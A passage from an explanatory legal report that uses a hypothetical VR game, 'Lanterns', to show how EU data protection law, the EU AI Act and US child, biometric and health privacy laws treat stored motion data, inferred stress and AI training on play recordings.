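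Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may help there, because it restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble adds that such decisions should not concern children.

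Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, so having a moderator approve every flag without thinking is not enough. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. That reasoning could apply to Modulate if Activision nearly always followed ToxMod's ratings.

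It is harder to decide which penalties are significant enough. A one-minute mute almost certainly is not, while a permanent ban that costs a Roblox creator their income very probably is. A child losing chat with school friends because the platform has their age wrong is somewhere in between. Article 16 of the GDPR may be more useful to that child, because it gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and does not limit them to one correction.

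## How the law treats movement and play data

European and American law protect a player's movements to very different degrees, depending on what the company does with them, how old the player is and where they live. An imagined headset game makes the differences easier to follow. In *Lanterns*, players carry a light through a maze full of monsters, and the company that runs the game does three things with their movements:

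- It stores head and hand motion for a year under each player's account ID, so that it can investigate cheating.
- It estimates from the motion how stressed a player is, and slows the monsters down when the estimate is high.
- It trains a model on the recordings to create computer-controlled characters that move like people.

The players include adults in Germany and an 11-year-old in Illinois.

### When movement is personal data

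The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and it applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. The *Lanterns* recordings are covered as long as the company keeps them under an account ID, even if it never learns the player's name.

Deleting the IDs takes the recordings outside the GDPR only if nobody could still identify the players by means reasonably likely to be used. What counts as reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the other information available and the current technology. If players also publish *Lanterns* recordings on a leaderboard, as *Beat Saber* players do, somebody could match the unnamed recordings to the named ones, and the company would struggle to show that its data is anonymous. Named recordings from a different game would be much less useful for matching. As models improve, recordings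 that were once anonymous could become personal data.

Many companies pseudonymise data by replacing names with codes and keeping the key. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. An EU agency had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed them under codes to the consultancy Deloitte, without having told these people that it would. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the court held that coded data is not always personal data for the party that receives it, but that the duty to inform people applies when the data is collected. The case arose under the EU institutions' own data protection regulation, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that it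 also guides private companies because the GDPR has identical definitions.

Suppose *Lanterns* sends coded recordings to a robotics company. The company could treat them as anonymous if it had no realistic way to identify the players. This is harder to show for movement than for most written comments, because the way a player moves may still identify them after their name is removed. The recordings remain personal data for *Lanterns*, which still holds the key linking the codes to players. It would have to tell players from the start who will receive the recordings.

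### When movement becomes biometric data

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include health data and biometric data processed to identify someone uniquely. A company usually needs explicit consent to use them. Biometric data can come from behaviour as well as from the body, so movement data can qualify if the company processes it to identify someone uniquely.

If *Lanterns* keeps its recordings to check for cheating, they are ordinary personal data. If it runs the same recordings through a model to find banned players who have returned under new names, it is processing biometric data to identify people. Its interest in keeping cheats out would then not be enough by itself to justify the processing. The GDPR treats photographs the same way. They become biometric data only when someone uses specific technical means to identify or authenticate the person in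 them.

This rule suits holiday photographs better than stored motion, because a thief who steals motion recordings can identify players just as easily whatever the company meant to do with them. The ordinary rules still require *Lanterns* to keep the data secure and collect no more than it needs, but the company does not have to get players' explicit consent merely because their movements could identify them.

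### When a guess about stress is health data

Under the GDPR, health data is personal data that reveals something about a person's physical or mental health, even if it doesn't come from a doctor or the person concerned. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's special protection for such data applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. So *Lanterns* could not avoid the rules by arguing that its model is often wrong, because the rules also protect people whom a model wrongly flags as having a health condition.

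Stress readings are a borderline case of health data. If a game uses a reading to slow the monsters for ten seconds and then deletes it, the reading reveals very little about the player's health. But a year of readings showing that a player has become steadily more anxious looks much more like health data, and the company should treat it that way.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning would classify all headset motion data as health data, because someone might infer a condition from it. That seems too broad, especially as the evidence that ordinary play reveals a person's health is weak. A more workable rule is to treat motion data as health data only when a company infers a condition from it or keeps it for that purpose.

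### A legal basis for training

A company also needs a legal basis for training on personal data. The most likely are the players' consent and the company's "legitimate interest", which does not require asking the players. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, explains how to apply legitimate interest to AI in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion guides regulators but does not bind the courts. It describes a three-step test, and *Lanterns* would have to pass each step in turn.

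The company must have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Making the monsters in the next version of *Lanterns* move naturally would probably qualify, but "future AI products" would be too speculative.

The training must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would do. This could be an obstacle for *Lanterns*, because Microsoft's *Quake II* model needed only a week of play. A regulator might ask why the company cannot use recordings of paid volunteers instead of everybody's. The company would then have to show that volunteers' movements are too few or too uniform.

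Finally, the players' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Much depends on what players could reasonably expect, given their relationship with the company, the setting in which it collected the data, and the possible later uses of the model. A player might expect the company to use play data to improve the monsters in *Lanterns*, but would be unlikely to expect it to train warehouse robots with that data. Publishing a privacy policy does not by itself mean that players could reasonably expect a use.

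A company that relies on legitimate interest must let people object. The GDPR allows the company to ask for reasons relating to the person's own situation, as Roblox does. The EDPB suggests also offering an opt-out that requires no reasons, and leaving some time between collecting the data and training on it so that people can object before training starts. That safeguard would be fairly easy to add to a game that already has account settings.

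Legitimate interest is not enough for health data. If the company behind *Lanterns* stores stress readings with the motion data and trains on both, it will probably need explicit consent for the stress readings. In the Meta case, the court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules. The company would therefore be safer keeping the stress readings out of its training files.

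The operator of *Lanterns* recorded the motion to investigate cheating. Unless players consent to its use for training, purpose limitation requires the operator to consider whether training is compatible with that original purpose. The relevant factors include how closely the purposes are linked, how sensitive the data is and how training might affect players.

### When a trained model is personal data

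The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers a model anonymous only if, for every person whose data was used to train it, the chance of extracting their personal data from the model or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. A model is not automatically anonymous because it holds only numerical parameters. Regulators have to decide case by case.

Some models cannot count as anonymous because of what they are designed to do. The EDPB gives the example of a generative model tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic that voice. The same would presumably apply to a model that copied one *Lanterns* champion's movements. It would also apply to a model that names the player in a recording, because its purpose is to provide information about the people it trained on.

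The *Lanterns* character model has a better chance of being anonymous because it was trained on all players' data together. To show this, the company could document how it prepared the data and test whether the model reproduces recordings or reveals whether a given player's data was used in training. It could also report how much data it used for each parameter. Microsoft's Muse had nearly 390 training tokens per parameter, which gave it less capacity to memorise each match than a lower ratio would. But no single figure is conclusive, and passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A model that anyone can download needs stricter testing than one available only to employees.

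Even an anonymous model can process personal data when someone uses it. The *Lanterns* stress model might reveal nothing about the people whose data it was trained on, but it still makes an inference about whoever is playing, so the GDPR applies to that inference.

If a company broke the law when training a model, the consequences depend partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, regulators have to consider whether the unlawful training affects the lawfulness of later use, and a buyer should have checked where the data came from. If the company can show that the model is truly anonymous and that its operation involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR no longer applies to that use. The company could still be fined for the original training, but it might keep the model. This usefully encourages companies to make models private, but it also lets them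 benefit from data they should not have used.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in November 2025. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that one change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not necessarily count as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. This could have greatly affected how the law treats motion data. Member states rejected the change and kept the existing definition in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026.

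However, they want to make AI training easier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that their position would allow training on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object, and add rules on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. White adds that it contains safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training and in biometric verification, which could affect headsets that recognise their owners by movement.

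None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate a common text. Until they finish, *Lanterns* has to follow the current GDPR.

### The AI Act's bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how they are used. Its bans on the most harmful uses have applied since 2 February 2025.

One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

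Slowing the monsters for a stressed player would break neither ban. Suppose instead that *Lanterns* waited until players were stressed and then offered them a brighter lantern for €5. This would be manipulative if the game hid what it was doing, but one small purchase is unlikely to count as significant harm. Stress is also not among the listed vulnerabilities. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the game repeatedly used stress to get children to spend large sums. The bans cover the worst cases of manipulation but probably miss many that players would resent.

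A third ban covers biometric categorisation, the use of biometric data to sort people into groups. Companies may not use it to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but the list does not include income or health. The *Beat Saber* researchers predicted ethnicity and political orientation from movement, so commercial versions of those two models might fall under the ban.

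### Stress detection at home, at work and in school

The AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Unlike the GDPR's special protection for biometric data, this definition applies whether or not anyone uses the data to identify a person. In its 2025 guidelines on the bans, the Commission counts body posture and movement as biometric data. It also states that the exception does not permit general monitoring of stress at work. This implies that it regards stress as an emotion, although the Act excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness.

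A school that used *Lanterns* in lessons would therefore have to switch off stress detection, as would an employer that used it for team-building, even though the same feature could be legal at home. The distinction is sensible because pupils and employees can rarely refuse. But a child whose friends all play *Lanterns* at home may also find it hard to refuse.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is allowed, subject to two sets of duties. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, anyone who deploys a permitted system must inform the people subjected to it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. *Lanterns* must therefore tell its European players that it infers their stress, no later than when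 they first encounter the system. The AI Act does not require it to ask their permission, though the GDPR may.

Emotion recognition is also on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company will have to manage risks, document the system, keep logs and provide for human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as emotion recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

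The company behind *Lanterns* could avoid the high-risk duties for much longer. For a system already on the market before December 2027, these duties apply only if the company significantly changes the design after that date. If it releases its stress detector in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it may never have to comply. But games change constantly, and it is unclear how many small updates would add up to a significant change. The bans apply even to systems that were already on the market.

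The amendment may also make bias easier to detect. To find out whether a stress detector or voice moderator makes more mistakes about disabled players, a company needs to know which players are disabled, and that is health data. The new rules let companies process such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system where the bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They may do so only where strictly necessary, and must delete the data afterwards. The provision does not require anyone to check systems outside the high-risk list for bias.

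For the character model, the AI Act offers players little. It contains no general requirement to ask people before training on their play.

### American protection for children

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so protection depends heavily on a player's age and state. The strongest federal rule protects children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, enforces it against services aimed at children and other services that know a particular user is under 13. The FTC published an amended version in April 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it.

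The amended rule counts biometric identifiers as personal information. It defines these as identifiers that *can* be used to recognise someone automatically, such as gait patterns, fingerprints and voiceprints. A company's purpose therefore matters less than under the GDPR.

The rule gives gait, or how someone walks, only as an example, so it could also cover the head and hand movements that a *Lanterns* player mostly makes. Studies have recognised players from these movements. The company could reply that a recording is not an identifier until somebody turns it into a template. Its argument is helped by the FTC's decision to drop a proposal to include all data derived from gait, voices and faces. The dispute hardly matters for the 11-year-old in Illinois, because the rule also covers information collected from a child and combined with an identifier, such as a persistent account number.

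*Lanterns* must get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting this child's data. It must also let the parent agree to the collection without agreeing to disclosure to other companies, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC stated in its explanation of the amendment that disclosing children's data to train AI is not integral. The parent can therefore let the child play without letting *Lanterns* send the recordings to the robotics company.

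A company that trains its own AI on the data does not have to offer this separate choice, so a parent may have to accept or refuse training along with everything else. However, the company may not require a child to disclose more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. A parent could argue that a maze game does not need a year of stored motion data. All these protections end when the child turns 13.

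### State laws on biometrics and health

Illinois has the best-known American biometric privacy law, and it covers adults too. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a company breaks the law negligently and $5,000 if intentionally or recklessly. If *Lanterns* negligently collected biometric identifiers from 10,000 people in Illinois, it could owe $10 million. This liability is probably why Meta does not store estimated body proportions for users there.

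The list of biometric identifiers in Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act includes only retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It does not include gait or any other pattern of movement. A headset camera's scan of the shape of a player's hand might fall under the law, while a recording of how the hand moved probably would not, even though the recording may be far better at identifying the player.

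Washington state's 2023 health privacy law covers more of what *Lanterns* does. It applies to gait patterns that contain identifying information and to health information that a company infers from other data with machine learning. *Lanterns* would generally need consent there to collect or infer such data beyond what the game needs. In many other states, an adult has to rely mainly on general consumer protection law if a game infers their stress.

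### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, although it was on by default for most of them. Only users in Illinois, Texas, Washington and the EU got a choice. Everalbum also kept photos from deactivated accounts. The settlement required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos.

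In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to a similar settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app used by children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that it had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

In these orders, the FTC required deletion because the companies had obtained or kept the data improperly, whereas in Europe the EDPB asks whether personal data remains in the model. A *Lanterns* model that had memorised no personal data could be kept under the EDPB's reasoning and still have to be deleted under an order like Everalbum's. The American approach is better at stopping companies from profiting from data they took unlawfully.

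FTC orders to delete models offer individual players limited help. The FTC chooses which companies to pursue, and settlements bind only the companies that sign them. A player who validly agreed to training and later changed their mind has no violation to report. Deletion also comes too late if others have already downloaded the model, which is possible with Muse.

European players can ask the company behind *Lanterns* to erase their recordings, but whether it must also change the model depends on whether the model still contains their personal data. Players cannot check this themselves, and the company has an incentive to conclude that the model is anonymous. Neither system gives players a simple right to have a model retrained without their data.

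### Consent in a headset menu

Many of these rules depend on consent, which a headset typically collects through a small menu just as someone wants to start playing. The menu might ask whether an app may use hand tracking. A player who agrees probably wants to see their hands in the game and has not considered whether the company may infer their stress. Google's guide for headset apps lists no permission for head position.

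Under the GDPR, consent must be informed, freely given and specific to each purpose, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. One tap on "allow" cannot cover playing the game, detecting stress and training a model. *Lanterns* would need a separate consent request for each purpose, because the device maker's standard permission menu does not provide one.

Under the American rule, the company has to verify that a parent agreed, for example through a card payment or an identity document check, so a child's tap is not enough. In Illinois, an electronic signature has counted as a written release since 2024, so a company could obtain the release through a menu if the menu first explained why the data is collected and how long the company will keep it.

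The table sets out how the laws apply to the three things *Lanterns* does, with the main gap for each.

| What *Lanterns* does | EU data protection law | EU AI Act | United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores motion | Personal data; stricter biometric rules only if used to identify someone | No specific duty | Parental consent under 13; movement is not on Illinois's list | Motion that could identify a player, but is not used to, gets weaker protection |
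| Infers stress | Probably health data if kept as a profile, which usually requires explicit consent | Banned at work and in education; elsewhere, notice since August 2026 and high-risk duties from December 2027 | Parental consent under 13; Washington covers inferred health data | A tap in a headset menu can pass for consent to an inference the player never considered |
| Trains a model | Consent or legitimate interest, with a right to object to the latter; the model may itself be personal data | No general duty to ask players | Separate parental consent before disclosing data for AI training; the FTC can seek deletion of models built on unlawfully obtained data | A player who leaves has no clear right to be removed from the model |
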